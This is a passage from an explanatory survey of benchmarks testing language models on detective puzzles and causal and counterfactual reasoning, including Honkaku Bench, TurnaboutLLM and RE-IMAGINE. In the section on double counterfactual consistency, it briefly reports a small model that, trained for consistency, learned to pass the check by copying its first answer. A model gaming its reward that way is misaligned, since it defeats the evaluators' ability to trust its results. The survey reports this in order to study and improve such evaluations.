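| Average student | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
| Best student | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.47 | 2.14 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 |
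| o3-pro | 1.81 | 2.46 | 2.14 |

Leelawat and Griffin estimate that the performance of AI models rose from the lowest quarter of the human range to about the top 5 per cent over nine months of 2025. They attribute about half of the rise to steady improvement from one release to the next and half to a jump when reasoning models arrived.

The "top 5 per cent" is an extrapolation. None of the five students scored as high as GPT-5, so the researchers fitted a normal curve to the students' scores and used it to estimate where GPT-5 would fall. Allowing for the small numbers of students and questions, they are 95 per cent confident only that GPT-5 is at the 86th percentile or higher. For GPT-4.1, the interval runs from 0 to 91, which is so wide that it is almost uninformative. The students may also have scored below their ability. Those who took longer scored higher, and the researchers suspect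 that paying double to the winner of each case discouraged players who expected to lose.

GPT-5 beat the best of five students by 0.50 points on the average over all stages but by only 0.11 on the final answers, so much of its advantage came from answering well before all the clues were in. The instructions asked for the most likely answer at every stage and encouraged guessing. Leelawat and Griffin describe GPT-5's early answers as bold leaps based on several slight clues that people easily miss. Investigators need this skill to decide where to look next, but an early answer that turns out to be right may have gone well beyond what the evidence forced at the time. The final scores are therefore more relevant to whether models infer what the evidence requires, and on those GPT-5 was roughly level with the best student.

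The scores also don't measure the argument behind each answer. The researchers told the models to answer "without explanations" and graded the answers by comparing them with the publisher's. When the researchers asked the models to discuss means, motive and opportunity before each answer, the scores did not clearly change.

Compared with people, the models did worse on the longer cases, although the longest had only about 4,000 words, far fewer than these models can take in. Leelawat and Griffin conclude that longer text harms the models' reasoning even at these lengths. It is hard to be sure from eleven cases that length is responsible, because longer cases may also have more suspects or more complicated plots. The researchers expected the strongest models to reach the highest achievable score on this test by the end of 2026.

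### Catching a witness out

To eliminate a suspect, a detective has to notice when two pieces of evidence contradict each other. *TurnaboutLLM* (Yuan, He et al., 2025) tests this skill with scenes from the Ace Attorney courtroom games and the mystery game Danganronpa. The model reads several witness statements and a list of exhibits, then has to pick the statement and the exhibit that cannot both be true. In one scene, the record puts the gunshots just after midnight on 25 December, but a witness remembers someone saying it was almost Christmas when the shots were fired.

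The test has 306 such problems. The researchers rewrote or removed those whose contradictions were too loose, and they accept any statement-exhibit pair on a list of correct ones, so the answers are more reliable than in many detective puzzles. They also wrote out the steps that lead to each contradiction, but score only the chosen pair. Guessing is much less of a problem than in a puzzle with four suspects, because an average problem has about 6 statements and 21 exhibits, or some 120 pairs.

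The best of twelve models, DeepSeek-R1, got 45.7 per cent right. When the researchers removed the descriptions of the characters and exhibits and left only their names, four models still averaged about 15 per cent. Yuan and colleagues treat this low figure as a sign that the models had not memorised the games. It also gives a rough idea of how often a model can find the right answer through plausible associations, such as choosing a bloodstained knife to contradict a witness who denies touching the weapon. Random choice would be right only about 1 per cent of the time.

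Asking ordinary models for a chain of thought barely helped, and wrong answers usually came after longer reasoning than right ones. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, since harder problems would make models both write more and fail more. The researchers found that the long chains often dwelt on a single pair. In one problem, GPT-4.1 considered one exhibit and answered wrongly after 111 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,418 tokens, narrowed the exhibits to three and found the right one. The number of alternatives a model considers may matter more than how long it reasons.

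GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 also improved by about 15 per cent when they received the whole transcript of the case up to that point, a prompt of about 44,000 words. Smaller models got worse. Leelawat and Griffin found that GPT-4.1 was one of the two models that did worse on longer cases, but length alone probably did not cause that decline, given its improvement here. These results all come from models released by early 2025, and Yuan and colleagues give no human scores.

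### Marking the whole solution

*Honkaku Bench*, published in June 2026, comes closest to testing whether a model can show what the evidence forces. *Honkaku* is Japanese for the "orthodox" school of detective fiction, which takes fair play especially seriously. The test's 70 cases come from a privately held, college-level murder mystery competition. None had appeared online, and experts had checked that each could be solved in only one way. The cases include locked rooms, false alibis and probability puzzles, some with maps or floor plans that the solver has to study.

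Five models attempted every case, using the software their developers supply for letting a model work in several steps and run programs. The competition's own marking guides award points for the method of the murder, the motive, the key clues and the deductions that connect them to the conclusion. A case counts as solved if the answer earns at least 90 per cent of the points. The percentages below come from the project's results page, *Can an AI solve a murder?*, and the numbers of cases follow from them:

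| Model | Full marks | Solved | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 cases (17.1%) | 24 cases (34.3%) | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 cases (7.1%) | 9 cases (12.9%) | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 cases (5.7%) | 7 cases (10.0%) | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 cases (7.1%) | 7 cases (10.0%) | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 cases (4.3%) | 7 cases (10.0%) | 42.1% |

Fable 5's lead is too large to be explained by the choice of cases, but the differences among the other four models are too small to be meaningful. All five scored far higher on partial credit than on complete solutions. The cases come from a competition that people entered, but the project reports no human scores, so it is impossible to say whether 34 per cent is poor or impressive. There appear to be no published results for models released since.

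Claude Opus 4.8 graded all the answers, including its own. A model might favour reasoning that resembles its own or that of another model from the same company. If Opus 4.8 favoured itself, it gained little, because it ranked itself far behind Fable 5 and level with GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Comparing an answer with an official solution is also much easier than finding the solution. Still, the project reports no comparison with human markers like the one Leelawat and Griffin made. With a 90 per cent threshold, a single point can also change whether a case counts as solved.

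### Same killer, different map

A detective story can also be a spatial puzzle. In "RPG JUMP", the characters are players in a game with seven temples on a grid. Every 50 minutes, a spell moves everyone, including the dead, to the nearest other temple. To find out who could have been alone with the victims, the solver has to work out where each jump leads, which depends on what "nearest" means.

There are two natural ways to measure the distance between temples that are Δx squares apart in one direction and Δy in the other:

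$$d_{\text{straight}} = \sqrt{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2} \qquad\qquad d_{\text{grid}} = |\Delta x| + |\Delta y|$$

The second, called *Manhattan distance*, counts the steps of a player who can move only up, down, left and right. Suppose one temple is three squares east, and another is two squares east and one north. Both are three steps away. In a straight line, the first is 3 squares away and the second only about 2.24, so the spell would always choose the second temple.

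A clue in the story shows whether distance is measured in grid steps or in a straight line. From temple 106, the next jump is equally likely to end at temple 104, 105 or 107, so all three must be equally near. On the actual map they are equally near in grid steps but not in a straight line, so the clue rules out straight-line distance.

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both found this clue. Fable 5 reasoned that characters in role-playing games move in four directions, so it used grid distance and mapped the jumps between temples correctly. A jump can be one-way, because a temple's nearest neighbour may itself have a nearer neighbour. Fable 5 used a one-way jump to work out where a killer could be with two victims and no witnesses. Opus 4.8 used straight-line distance, described its map as "verified correct", and based its case on jumps that don't exist.

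Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 named the same killer, but Fable 5 scored 16 out of 18 and Opus 4.8 scored 1. They would have tied in a test that asked only for the name. Fable 5's score of 88.9 per cent was too low for this case to count among the 24 it officially solved, though 17 out of 18 would have been enough.

In another case, "The Magic Door Murders", the door of a sealed bunker shuts about 40 seconds too early each night. Both models inferred from this that two time zones were involved. Fable 5 also inferred that there were two doors in different zones, with a space between them through which the killer escaped. It then eliminated every suspect but one and scored 20 out of 20. Opus 4.8 made up a plausible mechanism, accused the wrong man and scored 8. It had added a plausible story to a sound inference about the time difference, much as Semmelweis added matter from corpses to a sound inference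 about the students' hands.

### A program that verified the wrong premise

Fable 5 made a similar mistake in "(Not) Random Ball-Drawing", a probability puzzle whose numbers depend on what a hand gesture means and what a girl is wearing. It wrongly took the gesture to mean "12", a class number on a jersey, and derived a system of balls in groups of 12, 12 and 24. It then wrote a program that tried the possibilities and confirmed that this system met every stated condition. Fable 5 scored 5 out of 19 overall, with full marks on the one part that didn't depend on the gesture. Opus 4.8 scored 0.

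The program correctly showed that one hypothesis fits the conditions. To show that the evidence forces this hypothesis, Fable 5 would also have had to rule out other readings of the gesture.

The case also raises a doubt about the puzzle, because if a system based on "12" fits everything in the story, the evidence doesn't force the official answer. The expert check supports the other possibility, that some detail counts against "12" and Fable 5 either missed it or gave it too little weight. But that detail is presumably about what people usually mean by such gestures or wear on such occasions, in which case the solution rests partly on what is typical. Even an orthodox mystery may need some of that, because no writer can rule out every other meaning of a wave of the hand.

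### What goes wrong

Honkaku Bench sorts the models' failures by type. Faulty deductions and wrong conclusions typically made up 80 to 90 per cent of each model's failures, while missed clues accounted for at most two cases per model. GPT-5.5, unlike the rest, left the reasoning incomplete in 14 cases and reached correspondingly fewer wrong conclusions. It tended to stop before reaching a verdict, which is more cautious, but it did not solve more cases.

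The creators conclude that models notice the evidence and then reason badly about it. This fits RPG JUMP, where Opus 4.8 had the deciding clue but still drew the wrong map. It fits the ball-drawing case less well, because Fable 5 misunderstood the gesture it saw and then reasoned soundly from that misreading. Counting this as faulty deduction makes models look better at reading evidence than they were. "Wrong conclusion" also describes a result rather than its cause, so the figures don't show how often a model misread a clue and how often it made a false step afterwards.

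The software that let models run programs and work in several steps raised the average score by 7.8 points but not the number of solved cases, because it only turned very poor answers into mediocre ones. Running programs helped with the quantitative puzzles. In some of the other cases, working in several steps led a model to a wrong interpretation, and it scored lower than when it answered in a single step.

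According to the creators, models often stop searching once they have one consistent story, although the task is to find the only one the evidence allows. This would explain both the confident mistakes and the partial credit. A model can earn points for clues and sensible intermediate steps without checking whether a second suspect would fit as well.

### Setting out the hypotheses first

Criminal investigators and intelligence analysts have methods for avoiding that mistake, in which they list the competing hypotheses and compare each with the evidence. *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More* (Lee, Kang and Shin, 2026) tested such methods on ten language models, using the murder mysteries from *MuSR* (2023), a collection of stories that a program builds with the help of a language model.

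Each MuSR mystery starts from three facts per suspect, which the program expands into smaller details and then into a story. For instance, if a suspect could enter the study where the victim died, the story may mention a key to the study and explain how the suspect got it. The murderer is the suspect with a means, a motive and an opportunity. Some facts, such as belonging to a gang, are suspicious but have no bearing on guilt. They are included to mislead readers who rely on what murderers are usually like.

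In one of these stories, someone kills a dancer called Nathaniel with a blowgun dart in a dance studio. Homer trained with blowguns in the special forces, seems to have bought one recently, and was in a dispute with Nathaniel over money. Clara is an expert darts player with access to a blowgun. Nathaniel had stolen her necklace and cheated her through a fake charity, and witnesses saw her near the studio just before the murder. The answer is Clara, because the story gives Homer no opportunity to commit the murder.

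The story never shows where Homer was, so he can't be ruled out on the evidence alone. The first paragraph even calls him "the janitor", although he is a financial adviser later on, and a janitor at the studio would have had every opportunity to commit the crime. The program's rule for assigning guilt makes Clara the only answer. Salimi and colleagues included that rule in their prompt when they used the story in AbductionBench, so the models they tested could in principle deduce the answer.

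Gemini-3.8-Flash chose Clara after some confused reasoning about Homer's two jobs. Its last step noted that nothing placed Homer at the scene. The model judge marked this step as unhelpful because it was about the wrong suspect, and Salimi and colleagues present the case as a right answer disconnected from its reasoning. But under the rule in the prompt, Homer's lack of opportunity eliminates him, so the step supports the answer. A grader needs to recognise eliminations, which a judge can miss if it looks only for support for the right suspect.

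Lee and colleagues' method, PRISM, beat general-purpose prompting strategies on all ten models, large and small. When the researchers removed its parts one at a time, the stage that structures the hypotheses mattered most. Filtering out irrelevant information produced some of the improvement, and this stage accounted for 89 per cent of the rest. The researchers conclude that telling a model what to analyse works better than having it generate more lines of reasoning.

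This agrees with the signs from TurnaboutLLM that models go wrong by examining one possibility at length. But MuSR suits the method unusually well, because its stories name the suspects and come from a fixed set of facts about each one, so instructions on what to look for can closely match how the program made the puzzle. In a honkaku mystery, the solver has to think of hypotheses about the culprit's method as well as compare them. Listing the suspects would not have helped Fable 5 with the ball-drawing case unless it had also listed other meanings for the gesture.

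## Counterfactuals and but-for causes

Proving that B took the document doesn't settle whether it would have been gone by morning anyway. Finding a but-for cause requires working out what would have happened in circumstances that never arose, and these leave none of the traces that a detective uses to reconstruct real events.

### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a procedure for this. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, apply it to a simple equation:

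$$y = \beta x + u$$

Here *x* is the cause, *y* is the effect, *β* is the strength of the cause, and *u* stands for everything else that affects *y*. Suppose a gardener uses 3 kilograms of fertiliser and harvests 16 kilograms of tomatoes, and each kilogram of fertiliser adds 2 kilograms of tomatoes. To find out what the harvest would have been with 5 kilograms of fertiliser, one takes three steps:

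1. *Infer the background from what happened.* Since 16 = 2 × 3 + *u*, *u* must be 10.
2. *Change the cause.* Set *x* to 5 and leave *u* at 10.
3. *Predict the result.* The harvest would have been 2 × 5 + 10 = 20 kilograms.

The first step is a form of abduction that Miller and colleagues call "noise abduction". It makes the answer specific to this garden. If *u* is 4 in a typical garden, someone who skipped this step would predict a harvest of 14 kilograms, which is less than the gardener actually got with less fertiliser.

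The evidence forces the answer here because only one value of *u* fits. If the gardener remembers only that the harvest was above 15 kilograms, *u* could be anything above 9. The harvest with more fertiliser would then certainly have been above 19 kilograms, but the evidence doesn't determine whether it would have reached 21.

Miller and colleagues tested whether a network could learn the procedure. They trained small networks with the same design as GPT-2, an early language model, on sequences of numbers. Each sequence contained several pairs of *x* and *y*, a pointer to one pair, and a new value of *x* for that pair. To predict the new *y*, the network had to estimate *β* from all the pairs and get the background from the indicated pair. The network's error was close to the lowest possible. A version without attention, the mechanism that lets a network use earlier parts of its input, did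 no better than guessing the average.

Networks of this design can learn all three steps, but these networks were trained only on this task, and every training example included the correct counterfactual answer. Ordinary text seldom includes that answer, because nobody observes what would have happened.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Many causes don't produce their effect every time. Pearl therefore defined two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* applies when the cause and the effect both occurred, and is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The *probability of sufficiency* applies when neither occurred, and is the probability that the effect would have occurred if the cause had. Write *X* = 1 if the cause occurred and *Y* = 1 if the effect did, and let *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ be what the effect would be with and without the cause:

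$$PN = P(Y_0 = 0 \mid X = 1, Y = 1) \qquad\qquad PS = P(Y_1 = 1 \mid X = 0, Y = 0)$$

Suppose 90 per cent of pumps that run dry fail within a week, and 30 per cent of other pumps do. Assume that there is no confounding, which means that the pumps that run dry don't otherwise differ from the rest in ways that affect failure. Assume also that running dry never saves a pump. A hundred pumps must then divide up like this:

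| Number of pumps | If they run dry | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | fail | fail |
| 60 | fail | survive |
| 10 | survive | survive |

If all of them ran dry, 90 would fail, and 60 of those would otherwise have survived. The probability of necessity is therefore 60/90, or 0.67. If none ran dry, 70 would survive, and 60 of those would have failed if they had run dry, so the probability of sufficiency is 60/70, or 0.86. With *p*₁ for the failure rate with the cause and *p*₀ for the rate without it, the general formulas under these assumptions are

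$$PN = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} \qquad\qquad PS = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

Without the second assumption, the two failure rates don't determine the probability of necessity or the probability of sufficiency, even if an experiment measures the rates exactly. Running dry might trip a safety switch that saves *k* of the hundred pumps, which would otherwise have burnt out. For the failure rates to stay at 90 and 30 per cent, 60 + *k* pumps must then fail only when they run dry, and *k* can be anything from 0 to 10. The probability of necessity therefore lies between 0.67 and 0.78, and the probability of sufficiency between 0.86 and 1. An engineer or a model that reports a probability of necessity of 0.67 from the rates alone has assumed that running dry never saves a pump.

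### Two causes at once

The but-for test can also fail when everyone knows all the facts. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. The victim would still have died if only one of them had fired, so neither shot is a but-for cause. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. In *pre-emption*, one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, mention the standard example of Jim, whose enemies both stab and poison him. Jim dies of the stab wound before the poison can work. Without the stabbing, the poison would have killed him, so the stabbing is not a but-for cause even though it killed him.

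The main example is a bank that checks the credit of male applicants but rejects all women without checking theirs. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is refused. If Alice had been a man, the bank would have checked the credit record and refused the loan. If she had had good credit, the bank would still have refused, because it doesn't lend to women. By the but-for test, neither gender nor credit caused the refusal. But the bank never looked at Alice's credit, so her gender must have been the cause.

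Joseph Halpern and Pearl responded with a definition of *actual cause*, which Halpern later modified. In the modified version, *C* is an actual cause of *E* if it meets three conditions:

1. *C* and *E* both happened.
2. There are some other facts such that, if *C* had not happened and those facts had stayed as they were, *E* would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of *C* meets the first two conditions. (*C* may be a combination of events.)

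The facts held fixed when testing a cause are called *witnesses*. Alice did not fail a credit check. If that fact is held fixed and only her gender is changed, she gets the loan, so her gender is an actual cause. No choice of witnesses makes her credit an actual cause. If the fact that the poison did not kill Jim is held fixed, he lives without the stabbing, so the stabbing is an actual cause. With the two shooters, neither shot is an actual cause by itself, but the two together are.

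The verdict depends on which facts the description includes. If a description of the bank lists only gender, credit and the decision, it includes no failed check to hold fixed, so the definition identifies only gender and credit together as the cause. Urbaniak and colleagues also object that a single suitable witness is enough, however far-fetched. For example, someone drops a match far from a petrol station, and it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station and starts a fire there. The definition makes dropping the match a cause of the fire just as much as dropping it beside the pump would have been.

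Their alternative averages over many choices of witnesses, giving less weight to unlikely ones, and produces a degree of causal responsibility. It is also easier to compute: an exhaustive search for actual causes ran out of time at 17 variables, while their method got about 85 per cent of attributions right with 89 variables.

### Necessary causes in short stories

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested language models on problem cases of this kind. They took 15 scenarios from the literature on causation and wrote 14 more about reagents and crystals in a chemistry lab, in case the models had memorised the originals. For each scenario, the model had to judge whether an event was a necessary cause of the outcome and whether it was a sufficient cause.

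*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, reused these 58 questions after three experts on causal reasoning had removed ambiguities and changed six answers. In one scenario, Alice and Bob both order Carol to shoot at a window, and she does. Alice's orders always take precedence over Bob's. The old answer key counted Alice's order as a necessary cause of the broken window, but the new one doesn't, because Carol would otherwise have obeyed Bob. The old answer may reflect the intuition that Carol acted on Alice's order, but that is a judgment about the actual cause rather than about whether her order was necessary.

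In another correction, the experts inserted the words "when added" into a scenario about a crystal in a beaker. Someone adds reagent X to the beaker. If X touches the crystal, the crystal dissolves, and if it doesn't, Sam adds reagent Y, which also dissolves it. The original wording suggests that Sam would have added Y even if nobody had added X, so adding X was not necessary for the crystal to dissolve. In the corrected version, Sam adds Y if X, "when added", doesn't touch the crystal. Without X, Sam would then have done nothing, so adding X was necessary.

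Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model from early 2025, made 6 errors on 30 questions about necessary causes and 11 on 28 about sufficient ones. (The scenarios should supply 29 of each, so the split may be slightly off.) With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance. The written reasoning is more informative, because it shows that Gemini usually recalled the right definitions and considered what would have happened otherwise, but often misread the causal links in the story or drew a conclusion that didn't follow from its own reasoning. In one scenario, flowers die in hot weather unless someone waters them, and a neighbour fails to water them. Gemini concluded that the flowers would probably have died in the heat even with water, which may well be true of real flowers but contradicts the story.

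Kazemi and colleagues combined these questions with 142 others in which the model had to predict what most people would call the cause. On the full set of 200, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini both scored 54.0 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored 54.5. By contrast, o3-mini was far ahead of GPT-4o on tasks such as counting and arithmetic. The totals on the 200 questions are weak evidence of how well models identify necessary causes, because most of the questions are about opinion. In one, Suzy and Billy enter a room together and set off a motion detector that either of them would have set off alone. When asked whether Billy caused it to go off, 15 people said yes and 10 said no, so the correct answer is "ambiguous". Gemini also chose "ambiguous", but its reason was that the detector would have gone off without Billy.

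*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, by Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), describes an attempt to help models by building the theory into the procedure. For each event in a story, a model judged whether it was an actual, necessary or sufficient cause, whether it broke a norm and whether someone intended it. A fixed set of rules then turned these judgments into a yes or no. On 1,093 stories, this raised GPT-4's agreement with the majority opinion from 64 to 72 per cent and DeepSeek-R1's from 57 to 70. Four people averaged 66 per cent on a sample of 100. For GPT-4o, making the judgments without the rules didn't help, but adding the rules raised its score by ten points. GPT-4o may therefore have had more trouble combining the judgments into the answer that most people give than judging each event.

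### Neuron diagrams

Stories give a model other cues, such as who behaved badly. Philosophers who want to study causation without these cues use *neuron diagrams*, in which circles stand for events and lines show which events trigger or block others. In the standard diagram of pre-emption, C and A both occur. C triggers D, which triggers E. A would trigger B, which would also trigger E, but C blocks B.

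C is not a but-for cause of E, because without C nothing would have blocked B, and B would have triggered E. C is still a cause under Halpern's definition, because if we remove C while holding fixed that B did not occur, D does not occur, and so E doesn't either. A is not a cause, because removing it changes nothing that leads to E.

Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, put 25 such diagrams into words and asked chatbots what caused the last event to occur or not occur:

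| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

GPT-4's result isn't strictly comparable, because the other three models were told to give short answers naming only the earliest causes. That instruction may partly explain o3-mini's low score. An earlier version of ChatGPT had found the right causes in only one diagram.

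GPT-4 named the right causes in the pre-emption diagram, but its reasoning said that A had blocked B, when C had. In another diagram, it correctly inferred that F, the only event that could have stopped E, did not occur. It then concluded that E did not occur either, when it should have concluded that E did. A better definition of "cause" would not prevent mistakes like these, because they are made in tracing how one event leads to another.

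The same diagram shows how much the answer key depends on intuition. C triggers both B and D. B would trigger F, which would stop E, but D blocks F. C therefore both creates and removes the threat to E, and Vervoort and Nikolaev, like several philosophers, don't count it as a cause of E. Under Halpern's modified definition, C is a cause, because if B still occurs without C, nothing blocks F, and F stops E. Vervoort and Nikolaev took their answers from the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall where they could, and otherwise relied on their own judgment and on a definition they had built to fit these diagrams. A model whose answer differs from the key on such a case may still have traced every event correctly.

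### Changing one number

Arithmetic problems avoid disputes about the answer because a program can calculate the result of any change. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) translated grade-school word problems into short programs, altered the programs and translated the changes back into English. Suppose someone collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, earning 18 dollars. A counterfactual version keeps the story unchanged but adds at the end the assumption that the person had baked with 7 eggs, so the answer becomes 12 dollars.

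Most models solved about 95 per cent of the original problems. Nearly all lost about ten points when the researchers changed only the numbers in the story, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals. They lost more when a sentence at the end revised something earlier. The extra calculation step doesn't explain the larger drop, because the models were less accurate on revised problems with three steps than on original problems with seven. Some of the revised problems were faulty (about 7 per cent of the counterfactual ones in a manual check), but too few to account for the drop.

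To test necessity and sufficiency, Xu and colleagues turned the cause and the result into yes-or-no questions. In the egg problem, one could ask whether the person earns at least 15 dollars if 4 eggs go into the baking, and again if 7 do. The answer is yes for 4 and no for 7, so in this comparison using fewer eggs was necessary for reaching 15 dollars. They used a model's answers to many such pairs to calculate its implied probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, then compared these with the true values to get two *inconsistency rates*, which are both zero for a perfect reasoner.

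OpenAI's o1 had the lowest rates, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama models with 8 billion parameters had the highest. The comparison used only 50 problems. This order is plausible, since o1 was the only reasoning model, but it doesn't separate understanding of causes from skill at arithmetic, because a model that miscalculates the egg money will also get the necessity question wrong.

### Undoing the change

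Writing answer keys for counterfactual questions takes a lot of work, even with a program. *Better Think Thrice*, by Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), proposes a check called *double counterfactual consistency*, which needs no answer key for the test questions. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers the new version, then reverses the change and answers again. The first and last answers should match. In the garden example, a model should get 16 kilograms, then 20 with more fertiliser, then 16 again when it restores the original amount. The standard prompt does include a few worked examples with known answers.

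Lin and colleagues tried this on six small open models. Most models were accurate more often than they were consistent on grade-school mathematics, but consistent more often than accurate on questions about short programs. They interpret the first result as a sign of memorisation. A model that remembers the answer to a well-known problem can give it without being able to change the problem and then change it back.

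Consistency doesn't show that the counterfactual answer was right, though. A model that answers 16, 14 and 16 passes even though 14, its only answer to the what-if question, is wrong. A model can also pass by copying its first answer, since the usual version of the method puts all three steps in a single response. Lin and colleagues saw this happen when they rewarded a small Llama model for consistency and trained it for too long. They suggest stopping the training early, or running the three steps separately so that the model can't see its first answer when it gives the last. Failing the check is more informative than passing it. In the failures they describe, the model had usually failed to reverse its own change, and in one case it repeated the change instead.

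The check can still improve answers. Accuracy rose on altered mathematics problems from RE-IMAGINE when models had to try again until their first and last answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. The worked examples disrupted the Qwen models' usual reasoning, but these models also improved when given only instructions. On altered programs, the method helped the Llama models and made the others worse.

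### Open what-if questions

Most what-if questions people ask have no answer key and no equation. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 of them from sites such as Quora, the *xkcd What If* series and an alternate-history forum for a test called WhatIfBench. Of the questions, 113 are about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 about both. One is what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Nobody knows enough about the background to carry out Pearl's first step fully for these questions, and several different answers may be reasonable. Wang and colleagues therefore scored the explanation instead of the outcome.

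Each answer's final score is the average of two scores. For the *process score*, GPT-5.4 broke the answer into claims, identified the causal links between them and judged whether the text clearly supported each link. The score is the share of links that passed. For the *rubric score*, GPT-5.4 marked the answer against criteria written for that question, such as keeping to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty.

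GPT-5.5 did best, with 65.94 for process and 63.31 for the rubric. Wang and colleagues also sorted the faults in weak answers, meaning those with a final score below 60. An answer could have several faults:

| Model | Final score | Drifts from premise | Gap in causal links | Broken chain | Missing mechanism | Fails rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.62 | 14.5% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
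| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.11 | 30.3% | 60.6% | 41.3% | 34.9% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.33 | 38.8% | 61.9% | 47.0% | 47.8% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.12 | 35.5% | 70.3% | 37.0% | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.26 | 38.8% | 59.9% | 55.3% | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 51.99 | 38.6% | 66.5% | 48.7% | 48.1% | 46.8% |

The percentages are shares of each model's weak answers, so they don't measure how often a model makes these mistakes overall. Gaps in the causal links were the most common fault for every model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' failures are mainly structural, and that fluent stories often hide fragile causal reasoning.

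That conclusion needs qualification, because the process score measures whether an answer states its causal links, not whether they are true. Suppose an answer claims that without smartphones far fewer people would have bought cameras, because phones taught them to enjoy photography. This link has a clear cause, effect and direction, so it could pass, although camera sales fell as smartphones spread. An answer may also lose points for leaving out a step that any reader could fill in. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The rubric penalises answers that ignore known constraints, but it also gives credit only for what the answer makes explicit. A low score may therefore mean that a model reasoned badly, or only that it explained its reasoning too briefly.

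Within those limits, the scoring seems fairly reliable. The process scores correlated at 0.81 with people's scores, while different people's scores correlated at 0.92 with each other. The judge and the top-scoring model, GPT-5.5, both come from OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about the size of that model's lead. All six models had higher process scores on science and technology than on history and society. Wang and colleagues think this is because mechanisms in science are more stable. A claim about what a falling object would do is also easier to state as a clear causal link than one about what a parliament would do.

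### Premises that contradict known facts

An answer to a counterfactual question can drift from its premise, for example by describing a world without smartphones and later mentioning people who order taxis with an app. Wang and colleagues found drift in 14.5 to 38.8 per cent of weak answers. They also cite two 2025 studies, by Khurram Yamin and colleagues and by Ishwar Balappanawar and colleagues, as evidence that models often return to real-world facts when a premise conflicts with what they have learned. Gemini's answer about the flowers seems to be a small example of this. The syllogism tests showed a related tendency, since models that answered in one word often rejected valid arguments whose conclusions were false in the real world.

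In terms of Pearl's procedure, a model that drifts back keeps facts that should have changed along with the cause. This is like setting the fertiliser to 5 kilograms and still reporting a harvest of 16. Keeping facts is sometimes correct, since Pearl's second step requires keeping the background, and Halpern's definition also keeps some later events. A reasoner has to know which facts depend on the cause and which of those the question allows to change.

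Some counterfactual premises don't determine a single answer. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model must suppose that 6 is a prime number and then say whether 6 is divisible by 2. If 6 were prime, the answer would be no, but 6 would also still be twice 3 unless one gives up more of arithmetic, and the question doesn't determine how much to give up. A model that answers "yes" may have ignored the premise, or it may have kept the part of arithmetic that seemed least open to doubt. Tests of drift are therefore clearest when the premise could have been true, as in the smartphone example.

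Lin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training data, which they say covers only factual questions. This seems too strong, because models also train on novels, war-game scenarios and textbook exercises that start from false assumptions. But factual text is far more common, and a well-known fact may appear thousands of times for each text that supposes the opposite. Unfamiliarity seems to be part of the problem, since Xu and colleagues found that most models did much better on altered problems when the prompt included solved examples of both original and altered problems.

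## How models and people weigh competing causes

Only one person took the document from the office, so clearing one suspect cast more suspicion on the others. Many causes aren't exclusive in this way. A pump may have both run dry and had a worn seal, so an engineer who finds the worn seal still has to decide how much reason is left to think the pump ran dry.

### Explaining away

Suppose the milk in an office kitchen is gone by noon. Dana eats cereal at work on half of all days. Omar makes milky coffee for visitors on half of all days, independently of Dana. The cereal and the coffee each finish the milk with probability 0.8. Other people's drinks finish it with probability 0.1.

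The *noisy-OR* rule combines these numbers by treating milk as left over only if it survives each cause separately. Write *b* for the background rate, *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the strengths of the two causes, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be 1 for a cause that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The probability of the effect *E* is

$$P(E \mid c_1, c_2) = 1 - (1-b)(1-m_1)^{c_1}(1-m_2)^{c_2}$$

With neither cereal nor coffee, this is 0.1. With one of them it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82, and with both it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964. Since Dana is as likely as not to have had cereal, the priors cancel in Bayes' rule. The probability that Dana had cereal, given that the milk is gone, is then

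$$\frac{0.82}{0.82+0.10} = 0.89 \text{ if Omar made no coffee} \qquad \frac{0.964}{0.964+0.82} = 0.54 \text{ if Omar did}$$

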